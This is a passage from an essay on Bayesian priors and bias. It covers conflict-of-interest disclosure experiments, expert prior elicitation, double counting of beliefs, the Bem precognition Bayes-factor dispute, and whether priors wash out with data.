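Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4. In response, estimators moved further from the suggestions, but only by about $2.50, an increase that could be chance. Their errors grew, and they earned less while the advisers earned more, although both earnings differences fell just short of statistical significance.

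Cain gives two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosure. They may exaggerate to compensate for how much they expect listeners to discount their advice, or they may feel that exaggerating is acceptable once listeners have been warned, which he calls "moral licensing".

Cain points out a flaw in the experiment. Participants tended to underestimate the jars, so an inflated suggestion was often closer to the truth than an honest one, and discounting it could make a guess worse. The average guess after disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right. Since the typical error was still larger with disclosure, some estimators must have discounted far too much and others far too little.

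Cain's second experiment, with 261 participants, used houses near the campus, which people could judge better. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. The four houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed interest in high guesses $236,000, and those who had to disclose it $255,000. This time, estimators did discount significantly after disclosure, which tended to make them more accurate. But the discounting also had to offset the more inflated advice that came with disclosure. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore traced the worse advice to the two motives Cain had described, and found that disclosure could hurt the people it was meant to protect.

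People can fail to discount a suggestion even when they know which way it is biased. In another experiment in Cain's thesis, 112 students answered factual questions, such as the size of the United States population, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some read that the person who supplied the suggestion wanted them to answer too high, others that the person wanted them to answer too low, and others that the suggestion was random. The rest got a vague warning. The students' answers followed the suggestions strongly, and the type of warning made no significant difference.

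Other experiments have been more favourable to disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, sanctions or professional norms reduced the harm in some of them, but argue that disclosure works best in laboratories that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier results, but the argument applies to Mayo's journalist, who believes what she writes.

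An estimator in the coin experiment learnt which way the adviser's interest pointed but not how many dollars to take off. A stated prior, as Silver proposes, does supply an amount. However, the table suggests that almost all of the distortion in the advice was deliberate. Advisers' suggestions in the disclosed group were about $7 above their private estimates, while those private estimates were only $1.33 above the ones in the group with no conflict, a difference that could be chance. Advisers could have removed most of the distortion by sincerely stating what they thought a jar was worth, but they stood to lose money by doing so. Mayo's doubt that people are willing to state their biases applies to these advisers. Her doubt that people are able to do so applies more to the journalist, whose leaning has probably affected what she sincerely believes.

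### How an expert's knowledge becomes a prior

Sincere experts still have to turn what they think into numbers, and elicitation, a structured interview, is meant to help them do it. In *Expert agreement in prior elicitation and its effects on Bayesian inference*, Stefan, Katsimpokis and colleagues (2022) interviewed six researchers at the University of Amsterdam about the size of effects in their own fields. Two were social psychologists, two were cognitive neuroscientists and two were developmental psychologists. One measure was Cohen's δ, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

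The interviewer first asked each expert to imagine a typical small-to-medium effect in the field and to assume that it was real and in the predicted direction. The expert said which size was most probable and which range of sizes was possible, then placed virtual chips on a grid with ten columns covering sizes from 0 to 1, putting more chips where a size seemed more plausible. Someone who put 5 of 20 chips between 0.3 and 0.4 was giving that range a probability of about a quarter. A computer program fitted a smooth curve to the chips. The expert could then adjust the curve's centre and spread until it matched what he or she believed, and that curve was the prior. The expert then did the same for correlations.

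The peaks of the six priors for δ ranged from 0.1 to 0.6. The two social psychologists' priors peaked at 0.1 and 0.55, even though they worked in the same field and had answered the same question. Three of the experts put more than 70 per cent of their prior above 0.5, so they regarded effects as "small to medium" that are larger than medium by convention.

Stefan and colleagues then used each prior to reanalyse 1,710 published tests, half of them comparisons of averages and half correlations. For most pairs of experts, the Bayes factors favoured the same hypothesis in more than 90 per cent of the tests. But agreement with Expert 1, the social psychologist whose prior peaked at 0.1, fell as low as 77.5 per cent for correlations and 87.7 per cent for comparisons of averages. An alternative hypothesis of tiny effects makes nearly the same predictions as "no effect", so the data do little to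 distinguish them.

Experts agreed less about the strength of the evidence. When the researchers counted a Bayes factor above 10 or below 1/10 as strong evidence, several pairs of experts agreed in 80 per cent of tests or fewer, and Expert 1's prior agreed with one other prior in only 47 per cent. But no test gave strong evidence for an effect under one prior and strong evidence against it under another. Many differences between Bayes factors also did not matter in practice. For a correlation of 0.3 in a sample of 260, two experts' priors gave Bayes factors of about 110,000 and 60,000. Either would make someone who started from even odds practically certain of an effect.

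These results are reassuring about ordinary disagreement between experts, but they don't measure prejudice. The interviewers told the experts to assume that there was an effect and that it had the expected sign, so the interviews left out the prior odds, on which a reader with a prior probability of 0.02 and a reader with one of 0.5 differ. People with something to gain or lose are likely to disagree about those assumptions. The interviewers also asked about effects in general, and a researcher who has built a career on one effect might answer quite differently about that effect.

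The interviewer's choices also affect the result. *Practical Challenges and Methodological Flexibility in Prior Elicitation* (2022) warns that different ways of setting up an interview, conducting it and combining several experts' answers could produce very different priors from the same people. Experts' satisfaction with their own curves does little to guard against errors. In *Proposal for a Five-Step Method to Elicit Expert Judgment* (2017), Veen, Stoel and colleagues tried out a version of the chips on nine university-educated adults. All nine said that the final curve accurately represented their beliefs, although three had not understood what the chips meant in at least one version.

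### Ranking directors by their forecasts

Veen and colleagues then compared experts' priors with what later happened. They invited seven of 11 directors at a large financial institution, chosen at random, and four took part. After practising on their own sales team, each director forecast the average turnover per professional in the whole country for the first quarter of 2016.

Earlier reviews had found that people are poor at putting numbers on variability, so the researchers asked separately for a best guess and for the uncertainty around it. A director placed chips to show how turnover was spread among the professionals, or worked out a national total in some other way. The software showed the resulting curve, and the director accepted or corrected it. The director then gave reasonable lower and upper limits for the average and accepted or corrected the resulting curve, which became the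 prior.

The actual figures for 104 professionals then came in. In *Using the Data Agreement Criterion to Rank Experts' Beliefs* (2018), Veen, Stoel and colleagues scored each director's prior by its information loss. They divided the probability the data give each value by the probability the director gave it, then averaged the logarithm of this ratio over the values that the data make plausible. A prior that matched the data perfectly would score 0, and one that gave almost no probability to the right region would have a very large loss. For comparison, they also scored a prior that treated every value from 0 to 5 as equally likely. To protect business secrets, all figures are on an altered scale, on which the actual average was 2.29.

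| Prior | Best guess | Standard deviation | Information loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | 2.15 | 0.09 | 1.43 |
| Director 2 | 2.16 | 0.07 | 2.86 |
| Director 3 | 1.97 | 0.11 | 5.76 |
| Director 4 | 2.35 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Every value from 0 to 5 equally likely | none | none | 2.55 |

Director 4 did best by a wide margin. Directors 1 and 2 made nearly the same guess, but Director 2 was surer of it and lost twice as much information. A Bayes factor penalises overconfidence less and slightly favours Director 2 over Director 1, by 1.22 to 1. That figure comes from a 2019 *Correction* by Veen, Stoel and colleagues, which fixed a coding error in their first Bayes factors and left their main conclusions unchanged. Directors 2 and 3 did worse than the uninformative prior, although for Director 2 this depended on how wide the researchers made that prior.

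This is a fair way to score a forecast, but with four people and one quarter, luck may explain much of the result. The scores also don't show why a forecast was wrong. Veen and colleagues suggest that Director 3 lacked some relevant knowledge, but a director who expected head office to set targets from the forecast might guess low on purpose and get the same score. If a director's forecasts were low quarter after quarter, however, head office could measure the shortfall and add it back, even if the director never admitted a bias. Scientists seldom state priors for quantities that are later measured so exactly, so few of them build up a record that would allow this correction.

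### Counting a belief twice

A belief about the hypothesis belongs in the prior, not the likelihoods, but in practice it also affects how people judge the data.

Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, asked 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences to judge research reports, and surveyed working scientists on opposite sides of a controversial issue. In both studies, people rated research more highly when its results agreed with what they already believed. The effect was larger for ratings of overall quality than for ratings of specific points such as randomisation.

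Newer work has found similar results in other groups. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman had 94 people predict a study's outcome before reading the report. Those who predicted correctly rated the methods more highly and the findings as more important. In *Contested science*, people read summaries of scientific evidence, and a regression slope measured how strongly each person's interpretations varied with their prior beliefs. People with better insight into their own interpretations were less likely to become polarised.

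Judging a study by its result is sometimes reasonable. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* points out that favouring claims that fit one's beliefs can be a rational strategy when plenty of reliable evidence supports those beliefs, or a motivated bias when the aim is to protect them. Koehler also argued that a Bayesian might be able to defend what the scientists in his study did. The problem is what they do next, as a small calculation shows.

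Suppose a sound trial gives a favourable result with probability 0.6 if the treatment works and 0.1 if it does not, as in the first example. A flawed trial gives a favourable result with probability 0.35 in either case. Before seeing the result, everyone thinks there is a 0.2 chance that this trial is flawed. The likelihoods are then

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.55 if the treatment works,

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.15 if it does not,

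and the Bayes factor is 0.55 / 0.15, or about 3.7.

After a favourable result, a sceptic who gave the treatment a 0.02 probability of working should raise it to 0.07. By Bayes' theorem, the sceptic should also raise the probability that the trial is flawed from 0.2 to 0.44, because a favourable result was unlikely unless something had gone wrong. An enthusiast who gave the treatment a 0.9 probability of working should lower the probability of a flaw from 0.2 to 0.14. The two now disagree about the trial's quality, and both are reasoning correctly.

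It would be a mistake to recalculate the Bayes factor with the revised opinion of the trial. The sceptic would get 2.3 instead of 3.7, and the enthusiast 4.2. The sceptic's doubt about the treatment has already lowered the posterior through the prior of 0.02, and would now lower it again through the 0.44. After one trial the error is small, with a posterior of 0.045 instead of 0.07. But if the sceptic repeats the mistake with every trial, the posterior after three separate favourable trials is 0.23, when it should be 0.50.

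Stating a prior doesn't protect readers from this double counting. If the sceptic reports a prior of 0.02 and a posterior of 0.045, readers who divide out the prior get a Bayes factor of 2.3 and mistake it for the strength of the trial's evidence. The double counting would be easy to spot if reviewers wrote down their opinion of the trial before they knew its result, and nothing else would reliably reveal it. In practice, reviewers seldom do the calculation. They think less of a study whose result is unwelcome, so their prior belief affects their judgement without being stated as a number.

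Analysts who work directly with data can have the same problem. *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* reports what teams of researchers believed before and after they analysed data on religion and well-being. Beforehand, 74 per cent of the teams thought it likely that religious people report higher well-being, and afterwards 95 per cent did. The data may well have justified the change, but the teams' earlier beliefs could also have influenced their analysis, and a record of beliefs before and after cannot separate these two explanations.

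Eidels (2023), in *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*, asks how other scientists should allow for this. In his example, Alex has published a dozen papers supporting theory A, Bea has published about as many against it, and each now reports an experiment that supports A. Many people would find Bea's result more convincing, and they have a reason to if a scientist's leaning can affect results, though it seems unfair to count hers for more if both worked with the same rigour. If Alex's leaning gives him a 0.7 chance of a result favouring A when A is right and 0.3 when it is wrong, and Bea's gives her 0.5 and 0.1, then her result has a Bayes factor of 5 and his about 2.3.

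These figures are invented, and Alex's stated prior would not supply them. If Bea knows only that he gives theory A a probability of 0.9, she cannot tell how far that belief affects his experiments. Eidels considers self-reported beliefs subjective and often biased, and suggests that software might one day estimate a scientist's leaning by counting papers for and against a theory. But a dozen papers in favour of A may also be Alex's evidence for A, so the count would reflect both his background information and his leaning, as a prior does.

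### What reaches the prior and what does not

A sincere prior can include the part of a bias that has changed what someone believes about the question. If wishful thinking has moved the shareholder's opinion of the treatment from 0.35 to 0.2, the 0.2 includes the whole shift, and a reader who replaces it with another prior removes that shift from the posterior. The shareholder only has to state his actual opinion, even if he doesn't know it is biased.

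However, a reader can't tell from the 0.2 that 0.15 of it is missing. The coin experiment could measure such a shift because Cain and his colleagues randomly chose which advisers had a reason to want high guesses, and could compare their private estimates with those of the other advisers. Nobody can randomly assign shareholdings to scientists. Someone could elicit priors from ten researchers with shares and ten without, but the shareholders may also know more about the treatment, so a gap between the groups could reflect either bias or knowledge.

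Other effects of a bias don't appear in the stated prior. Advisers who exaggerate on purpose are unlikely to state a sincere prior. If a bias has made a reviewer harsher on unwelcome studies, it affects the likelihood, and readers can't remove that effect by replacing the prior, just as they couldn't restore the study that the journalist left out.

Mayo's own remedy is to test theories by "adversarial" methods, which do not depend on scientists knowing their own biases. In the quiz post on Error Statistics, she wrote that scientists are not disinterested, and that science advances because these methods test a theory however much its author wants it to succeed. Research on the blind spot gives her some support, since people notice bias more readily in others than in themselves. But opponents tend to overestimate others' bias, so they too should have to identify the study that the reviewer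 left out or marked down.

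## What did stating priors achieve in the dispute over precognition?

Mayo wants a theory's opponents to test it, because its author may not notice or admit a bias. In 2011, believers and sceptics analysed the same nine experiments on precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events. Both sides published their priors and argued about them in print. If stating priors helps scientists deal with one another's leanings, it should have helped here.

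### Nine experiments in reverse

Daryl Bem, a social psychologist at Cornell University, tested well-known psychological effects with the usual order of events reversed. For instance, people recall words better if they rehearse them before a memory test. In *Feeling the Future* (2011), Bem had people rehearse the words after the test and reported that this also improved their recall. The paper, which appeared in the leading journal of social psychology, described nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants.

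In Experiment 1, 100 participants guessed whether a picture would appear on the left or the right of a screen, before the computer had placed it. They were right 53.1 per cent of the time when the picture was erotic, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance, and did no better than chance with the other pictures.

The participants' average score was 3.1 percentage points above chance. The standard deviation of their scores was about 12 points, so the effect size was about 0.25. The average effect size over all nine experiments was 0.22, which is small by convention.

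Bem found a statistically significant effect in eight of the nine experiments. He used one-sided tests, which count only results in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. With two-sided tests, seven of the nine would have been significant.

### Two priors for the size of the effect

The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and three colleagues in Amsterdam replied in the same journal with *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, in which they computed Bayes factors for Bem's results. This required a prior for how large the effect would be if precognition existed, and they used a default, the Cauchy distribution with scale 1. Its density at an effect of δ is 1/(π(1 + δ²)), which peaks at zero like a normal distribution but falls away much more slowly. It gives a total probability of one half to effects above 1 or below −1.

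Bem and two statisticians, Jessica Utts and Wesley Johnson, replied in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?* that the default prior was wildly unrealistic. That prior gives a probability of 0.57 to effects of 0.8 or more and 0.06 to effects beyond 10. Given the spread of scores in Experiment 1, an effect of 0.8 would mean guessing right about 60 per cent of the time, and an effect of 10 would mean guessing right more than 100 per cent of the time.

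They instead proposed a "knowledge-based" prior, a normal distribution centred on zero with 90 per cent of its probability between −0.5 and 0.5. Its standard deviation is therefore about 0.3, and the probability of an effect beyond 0.8 in either direction is less than 0.01.

Jan Sprenger later made the exchange his main case study in *The Objectivity of Subjective Bayesianism* (2017), which reprints both sets of Bayes factors from Bem and colleagues' reply. A Bayes factor above 1 favours an effect, and one below 1 favours no effect.

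| Experiment | Two-sided p-value | Bayes factor, default prior | Bayes factor, knowledge-based prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 1.64 | 4.94 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 1.05 | 3.45 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 1.82 | 5.35 |
| 4 | 0.028 | 0.58 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.88 | 2.74 |
| 6 | 0.018 | 1.10 | 3.78 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.058 | 0.47 | 1.62 |
| 9 | 0.004 | 5.88 | 10.12 |
| All nine multiplied | | 0.632 | 13,669 |

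Sprenger's preprint contains two slips. It gives the last Bayes factor for Experiment 9 as 1012, but the table by Bem and colleagues has 10.12, and only 10.12 is consistent with their product. It also gives 0.43 as the default prior probability of effects above 0.8, but that is the probability of effects below 0.8.

The default column's figure for Experiment 6, 1.10, comes from Bem and colleagues, who merged two tests that Wagenmakers and colleagues had analysed separately. The separate tests had Bayes factors of about 0.32 and 0.29, both favouring no effect.

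The knowledge-based prior is much narrower, so it gives the larger Bayes factor in all nine experiments, usually by a factor of three or four. This rarely matters much in a single experiment, since the two priors favour the same hypothesis in six of them, and in the other three the evidence is weak at most under either prior. But the nine ratios multiply to about 20,000.

### How each side defended its prior

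Wagenmakers and colleagues said that their default test represented a lack of knowledge about the size of the effect. They "did not feel qualified" to assume anything more specific, especially on such a contentious subject. They also said they had not selected priors to obtain a desired result. The default supports their claim of good faith because it was already in the statistical literature, so they couldn't have tailored it to Bem's data.

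Bem and colleagues answered that researchers usually know something before they collect data. They cited a survey of 25,000 studies in social psychology with an average effect of 0.21 and a review of 208 studies with an average of 0.26. Reviews of earlier research found effects of 0.18 for telepathy and 0.28 for bodily reactions to events that have not yet happened. Bem and colleagues argued that if effects were often above 0.8, nobody would still be debating whether the effects exist.

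This is background information that readers can check, but some of it doesn't quite fit the prior. The 0.21 and 0.26 are correlations, equivalent by the usual conversion to effects of about 0.43 and 0.54 on the prior's scale. The knowledge-based prior gives only about a 16 per cent chance to effects larger than 0.43, so under it an average effect in social psychology counts as unusually large. The figures for telepathy and bodily reactions support it better, but Utts was an author of both reviews and Johnson of one. Bem and colleagues also chose their prior after Bem had published his results, and its width was close to the one most favourable to him.

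According to Sprenger, the sceptics disputed that effects are usually so small. They cited their own survey of two psychology journals, which suggested that substantial effects were as common as small ones. They never published their rebuttal in a journal, but Wagenmakers later posted it online. In *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, on Bayesian Spectacles, he wrote that he was "still happy with our arguments".

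The default prior also had a critic who didn't believe in precognition. Replication Index's *Wagenmakers’ Default Prior is Inconsistent with the Observed Results in Psychologial Research* (2016) points out that if true effects above 1 were common, psychologists would observe them often. The post criticizes advocates of Bayes factors for presenting their priors as defaults that needed no further justification when, to its author's knowledge, they had never checked those priors against data. The same blog later called on the journal to retract Bem's article, so sympathy with Bem can't explain the objection.

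### Why multiplying the Bayes factors is a mistake

Sprenger reports that Wagenmakers and colleagues rejected multiplying the figures in the table, and he treats the question as a technical one. The usual technical objection is that a Bayesian should update the prior for the size of the effect after each experiment, whereas multiplying the figures uses the original prior nine times.

The error can be very large. Suppose nine experiments each have 100 participants, each finds an average effect of exactly 0.22, and the standard deviation of the scores is known. The Bayes factors are then:

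| Prior | One experiment | Nine results multiplied | All 900 participants analysed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.85 | 0.23 | 73 million |
| Knowledge-based | 2.8 | 9,700 | 240 million |

With the default prior, one experiment slightly favours no effect, because that prior puts most of its weight on effects much larger than 0.22. But the experiment also shows that any effect must be small. Analysts who take this into account start the second experiment with a prior concentrated near 0.22, and the second result then strongly favours an effect. Analysts who return to the default prior each time discard what they learnt and lower the Bayes factor for the same reason nine times. When analysts do update, the order and grouping of the data make no difference, as Bayesian Spectacles' *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II* explains.

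Bem and colleagues stated the assumption that would justify their multiplication, which was that the nine experiments had independent effect sizes, so that learning one effect size would reveal nothing about the others. It is hard to see why someone who had just learnt that people can sense future pictures with 53 per cent accuracy would expect nothing similar in the next experiment.

The sceptics were therefore right to reject the multiplication, but in this simplified case the correct method helps Bem. Both priors give enormous Bayes factors for an effect, and those Bayes factors differ only by a factor of about three. This suggests that the sceptics' conclusion depended less on their prior than on analysing the experiments one at a time.

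They explained that decision in their original paper, writing that a combined result may only reflect experimenter bias and excess exploration in some of the experiments. They quoted an earlier sceptic who would not be impressed by 1,000 experiments and wanted "just one good experiment". This doubt concerns how Bem produced his data, and it would apply whatever the prior. Replication Index's *Why Wagenmakers is Wrong* (2018) argues that the crucial question was how strong the nine experiments were together, and that the sceptics avoided reporting a Bayesian analysis that would answer it.

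### The robustness plots

In an online appendix, Wagenmakers and colleagues recalculated their Bayes factors for Cauchy priors of many widths and plotted the results. They concluded that the evidence for precognition was non-existent or negligible over a wide range of these priors. Sprenger agrees, and concludes that the case against an effect was more robust than the case for one. By his reading, only Experiment 9 gives stable evidence for an effect, most of the others give stable evidence against one, and almost any other width for Bem and colleagues' normal prior would have supported their case less.

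His reading seems too strong. Even at the default width, four of the sceptics' ten tests favour an effect, and most of the ten Bayes factors are close to 1. The number of widths that favour the null hypothesis also depends on how far the plots extend, because every significant result favours the null once the prior is wider than Lovric's flip point. There is no need to take a flip point seriously if it lies among effects too large to be real.

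Bem and colleagues complained that the appendix considered only diffuse priors. They tried a Cauchy prior about a thirteenth as wide as the default, with 90 per cent of its probability within 0.5 of zero, and got a product of 1,964 in favour of an effect. The product has the same fault as before, but the comparison shows that the width of the prior mattered far more than its shape.

### Did the priors locate the disagreement?

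Without saying which side was right, Sprenger argues that stating priors let the two sides trace their disagreement to three sources: whether Bayes factors can be multiplied, how large effects in psychology usually are, and whether the special nature of parapsychology should affect the prior. He notes that both sides considered this transparency a great advantage of Bayesian methods. He doubts that a debate about p-values could have been as productive.

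Stating the priors let Bem and colleagues point to the 0.57 and explain what was wrong with it, and let the sceptics answer with a survey. Neither side had to accuse the other of prejudice. Bem and colleagues also made a concession by reporting two-sided p-values in their reply, after the sceptics objected to one-sided tests.

But Sprenger's list leaves out the largest difference between the two sides, their prior odds that any effect exists. Wagenmakers and colleagues gave precognition a probability of 10⁻²⁰, which is one in a hundred billion billion. With that prior, even Bem and colleagues' Bayes factor of 13,669 gives a posterior of about 10⁻¹⁶. The two sides could have agreed about every Bayes factor in the table and still reached opposite conclusions about precognition.

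Readers can also misunderstand a stated prior, as happened with the 10⁻²⁰. Wagenmakers and colleagues wrote that the number was for illustration and not meant to quantify their personal belief precisely. Bem and colleagues nevertheless described it as the sceptics' formal expression of their scepticism, and wrote that the sceptics had "admitted" to it.

Others who were open to Bem's results treated the sceptics' priors as prejudice. Goertzel (2010) complained that the sceptics wanted their preconceptions to bias the data analysis, although their Bayes factors did not depend on their prior of 10⁻²⁰. In *Bem et al reply to Wagenmakers et al*, the parapsychologist Dean Radin (2011) blamed "impossibly low" priors and thought that Bem and colleagues had shown this. But Bem and colleagues' main complaint was that the default prior on effect size gave too much probability to large effects. Both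 sides had published enough for readers to tell the two priors apart, but Radin still appears to have confused them.

### Assumption or allegiance?

Each side used a prior that suited its opinion, but each also gave reasons for its choice, so the priors disclosed more than the authors' opinions. The sceptics supported their low prior odds with background information, namely that nobody has described a mechanism by which the brain could receive information from the future, and that casinos make profits. Wagenmakers and colleagues calculated that a roulette player who foresaw the colour 53.1 per cent of the time, starting with €100 and betting €10 a spin, would have a 48.6 per cent chance of reaching €1 million before running out of money.

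A believer can dispute this argument by proposing a mechanism for precognition or explaining why it fails in casinos. The sceptics were also open to changing their minds. They calculated that about 2,000 participants with the average effect of Experiment 1 would overcome even the prior of 10⁻²⁰, provided that the study was flawless and the researchers had planned all of it in advance.

The Amsterdam researchers used the default prior as a convention, not as a statement of their beliefs about precognition. None of them thought that, if people could foresee pictures, the effect would probably be above 0.8. Caution may also have influenced their choice, since their abstract recommends tests that are "conservative rather than liberal" for anyone who wants to convince a sceptical audience.

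The knowledge-based prior is easier to defend as a background assumption because its authors based it on published effect sizes. Allegiance may still have affected which studies they cited and how they interpreted them. Someone outside the field would probably put less trust in telepathy research by people who already found it persuasive, and readers can't tell from the prior alone whether those people were right to trust it.

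Stating the priors gave both sides something definite to criticise, but it didn't bring them to agree about precognition. A useful test is whether anyone accepted a prior that hurt their own case. Bem and colleagues did not adopt the default prior, and Wagenmakers kept his view. The one critic that clearly broke with its own side was Replication Index, which rejected both the sceptics' prior and Bem's conclusion.

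### What neither prior included

The Bayes factors compare the hypothesis that there is an effect with the hypothesis that there is none. Both hypotheses assume that Bem's published results are a fair sample of what he found. The sceptics had given reasons to doubt this before they computed anything.

Experiment 1 tested erotic, neutral, negative, positive and romantic pictures, and only the erotic ones showed an effect. If precognition does not exist and the five tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5 per cent level is about 23 per cent. Experiment 5 tested women and men separately, although Bem wrote that earlier research showed no systematic sex differences. In a guide to writing articles, Bem had advised researchers to "go on a fishing expedition" for anything interesting in their data. Wagenmakers and colleagues had no objection to such searches as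 long as researchers report them and then test the findings on new data. Bem and colleagues replied that four of the nine experiments replicated others in the set.

Bem shared his data files in 2015. Replication Index's *My email correspondence with Daryl J. Bem about the data* reports that Experiment 5 combined two experiments of 50 people each, and that Experiment 6 combined three. Bem's article mentioned neither fact. The correspondence piece also reports that effects declined within the data, and that Bem offered no explanation.

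FORRT's *Feeling the future*, an entry in a register of replications, lists eight attempts by other laboratories to repeat the experiments, of which seven failed and one had mixed results. One group tried the recall experiment three times with 150 people in total and got a combined one-sided p-value of 0.83.

A prior could have included these doubts, but only as a prior for a third hypothesis. Goldstein did this with Harry's coin flips by giving a separate probability to a flawed experiment or cheating. Suppose a reader gives precognition a probability of one in a million and gives a probability of one in 100 to the hypothesis that selective reporting produced Bem's results. Suppose also that such results are equally probable under either hypothesis. If the reader accepts Bem and colleagues' Bayes factor of 13,669 in full, the probability of precognition rises to about one in 10,000, and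 the probability of selective reporting rises to 99 per cent. A reader who left out the third hypothesis would give precognition a probability of about one in 74.

In a passage that Bem and colleagues quote, Bem wrote that it might be more logical for someone with a low prior for precognition to suspect a hidden flaw in an unfamiliar analysis than to accept the effect. Yet neither side assigned a probability to such a flaw.

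The sceptics' 2011 paper also listed precautions, most of them unrelated to priors. They included choosing participants, materials and analysis before collecting data, publishing all of these, and running the experiment with a true sceptic. A note added in 2023 to Replication Index's *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (2018) describes a later collaboration between Bem, other believers and sceptics that found no evidence of an effect. The project's published report gave methodological biases as the likely explanation for the earlier positive results. In *The Psi of Eros*, Wagenmakers (2023) cites the same study when he answers "No, they can't" to the question of whether students can anticipate an erotic picture.

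## When does the choice of prior stop mattering?

In the simplified version of Bem's experiments, the two sides' priors led them to favour different hypotheses after 100 participants but the same one after 900. Bayesians often cite cases like this in reply to worries about biased priors. They argue that with enough data the prior's influence becomes negligible, so a prejudiced starting point does no lasting harm.

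### Two hundred trials or two thousand

Suppose a sceptic and an enthusiast want to estimate a treatment's success rate. Each states a Beta prior, one of a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. A Beta(a, b) prior has a mean of a/(a + b), and after s successes in n trials the posterior mean is

(a + s) / (a + b + n).

A Beta(a, b) prior therefore has the same effect as having already seen a successes and b failures. Laplace's rule for the barrel of balls is the case where a and b are both 1. The sceptic starts with Beta(2, 8), as if two of ten earlier patients had recovered, and the enthusiast starts with Beta(8, 2), as if eight had. The treatment then succeeds in exactly 60 per cent of trials.

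| Trials | Sceptic's estimate | Enthusiast's estimate | Sceptic's probability that the rate is above one half | Enthusiast's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| 200 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.99 | over 0.999 |
| 2,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

The gap between the two estimates is 6/(n + 10), so ten times as much data makes it roughly ten times smaller. After 20 trials, a patient would still get opposite advice about whether the treatment works more often than not, depending on which estimate was used, but after 200 the advice would be the same.

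People who start with different priors can keep disagreeing about finer questions long after their estimates nearly match. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates a coin with a 0.65 chance of heads. A sceptic starts with Beta(1, 8) and an optimist with Beta(8, 1). After 600 tosses, 64.3 per cent of them heads, their estimates are only about 0.01 apart. But the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same claim has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. They differ most on whether the chance of heads is above about 0.64, to which the sceptic gives a probability of 0.385 and the optimist 0.615. This difference shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses, so reducing it to 0.01 would take about 340,000 tosses.

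### What the convergence theorems assume

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known general result in 1962. They showed, roughly, that two people who see the same endless stream of data will come to agree about all future data, as long as they give probability zero to the same things. If the enthusiast thinks something possible that the sceptic has ruled out, the enthusiast can't count on agreement. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a related result in 1982.

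Blackwell and Dubins's theorem guarantees agreement only with probability one under the two people's own priors. Both people in the coin example spread their priors smoothly from 0 to 1, so each gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65. QuantEcon notes that the theorem therefore doesn't cover that coin. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem covers simple cases like this one.

The theorems also put no limit on how long agreement will take. Sprenger, who defends subjective Bayesianism, accepts that they apply only to infinite data, so they cannot show that scientists with an ordinary dataset will agree. The sceptics' illustrative probability of 10⁻²⁰ for precognition is not zero, so in principle enough evidence would outweigh it. But it would take 26 independent experiments, each with a Bayes factor of 6, to raise it to even odds.

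Kyburg (1993), in *The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning*, pointed out that for any two people who are uncertain about a hypothesis, some body of evidence would bring them close together, but any given body of evidence would still leave some such pairs as far apart as you like. For example, three trials with a Bayes factor of 6 each multiply the odds by 216 in total, which raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.995 but a probability of one in a million to only about 0.0002. Kyburg's practical complaint was that he and a friend may have to agree on what to do today, before the evidence has made their probabilities alike.

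The condition about zeros is also more demanding than it looks. Someone certain that a coin is fair and its tosses independent will give heads a probability of one half on the next toss, however many heads have come up. Kyburg observed that the theorems have to exclude such a person as an extremist, although many people are surer that coin tosses are independent than they are of most other things.

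Fisher raised a more basic objection in 1934, which Mayo quotes in *Objectivity and Auditing*. If priors wash out, he asked, "what the expression is doing in our reasoning at all", and could we draw the same valid conclusions without the prior? Mayo adds that Bayesians who make this argument are relying on the long run, which they criticise frequentists for doing, and that eventual agreement does not help anyone criticise today's study.

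Fisher's question is a good one for anyone who defends priors only on the grounds that they wash out. After 2,000 trials, the sceptic and the enthusiast could both have left out their priors and reported 0.60. After 20 trials, the priors still matter a great deal, so this defence fails when the choice of prior affects the result. A prior based on good background information is easier to defend because it improves the estimate while data are scarce. Such a prior ought to lose its influence as better evidence arrives. But a prior that expresses a prejudice does its harm in the same early period, when people are least likely to notice.

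### Moving apart on the same report

The sceptic and the enthusiast agreed about what each success or failure meant. In his textbook *Probability Theory*, published posthumously in 2003, Jaynes gave an example in which people disagree about what the evidence means. Three viewers hear a television commentator announce that a widely used drug is unsafe. All three are sure that he would say this if the drug were unsafe, but they differ over how likely he would be to say it if the drug were safe.

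| Viewer | Prior that the drug is safe | Probability that he would call a safe drug unsafe | Posterior that the drug is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, who trusts him | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| B, who finds him erratic | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| C, who thinks him a scoundrel | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

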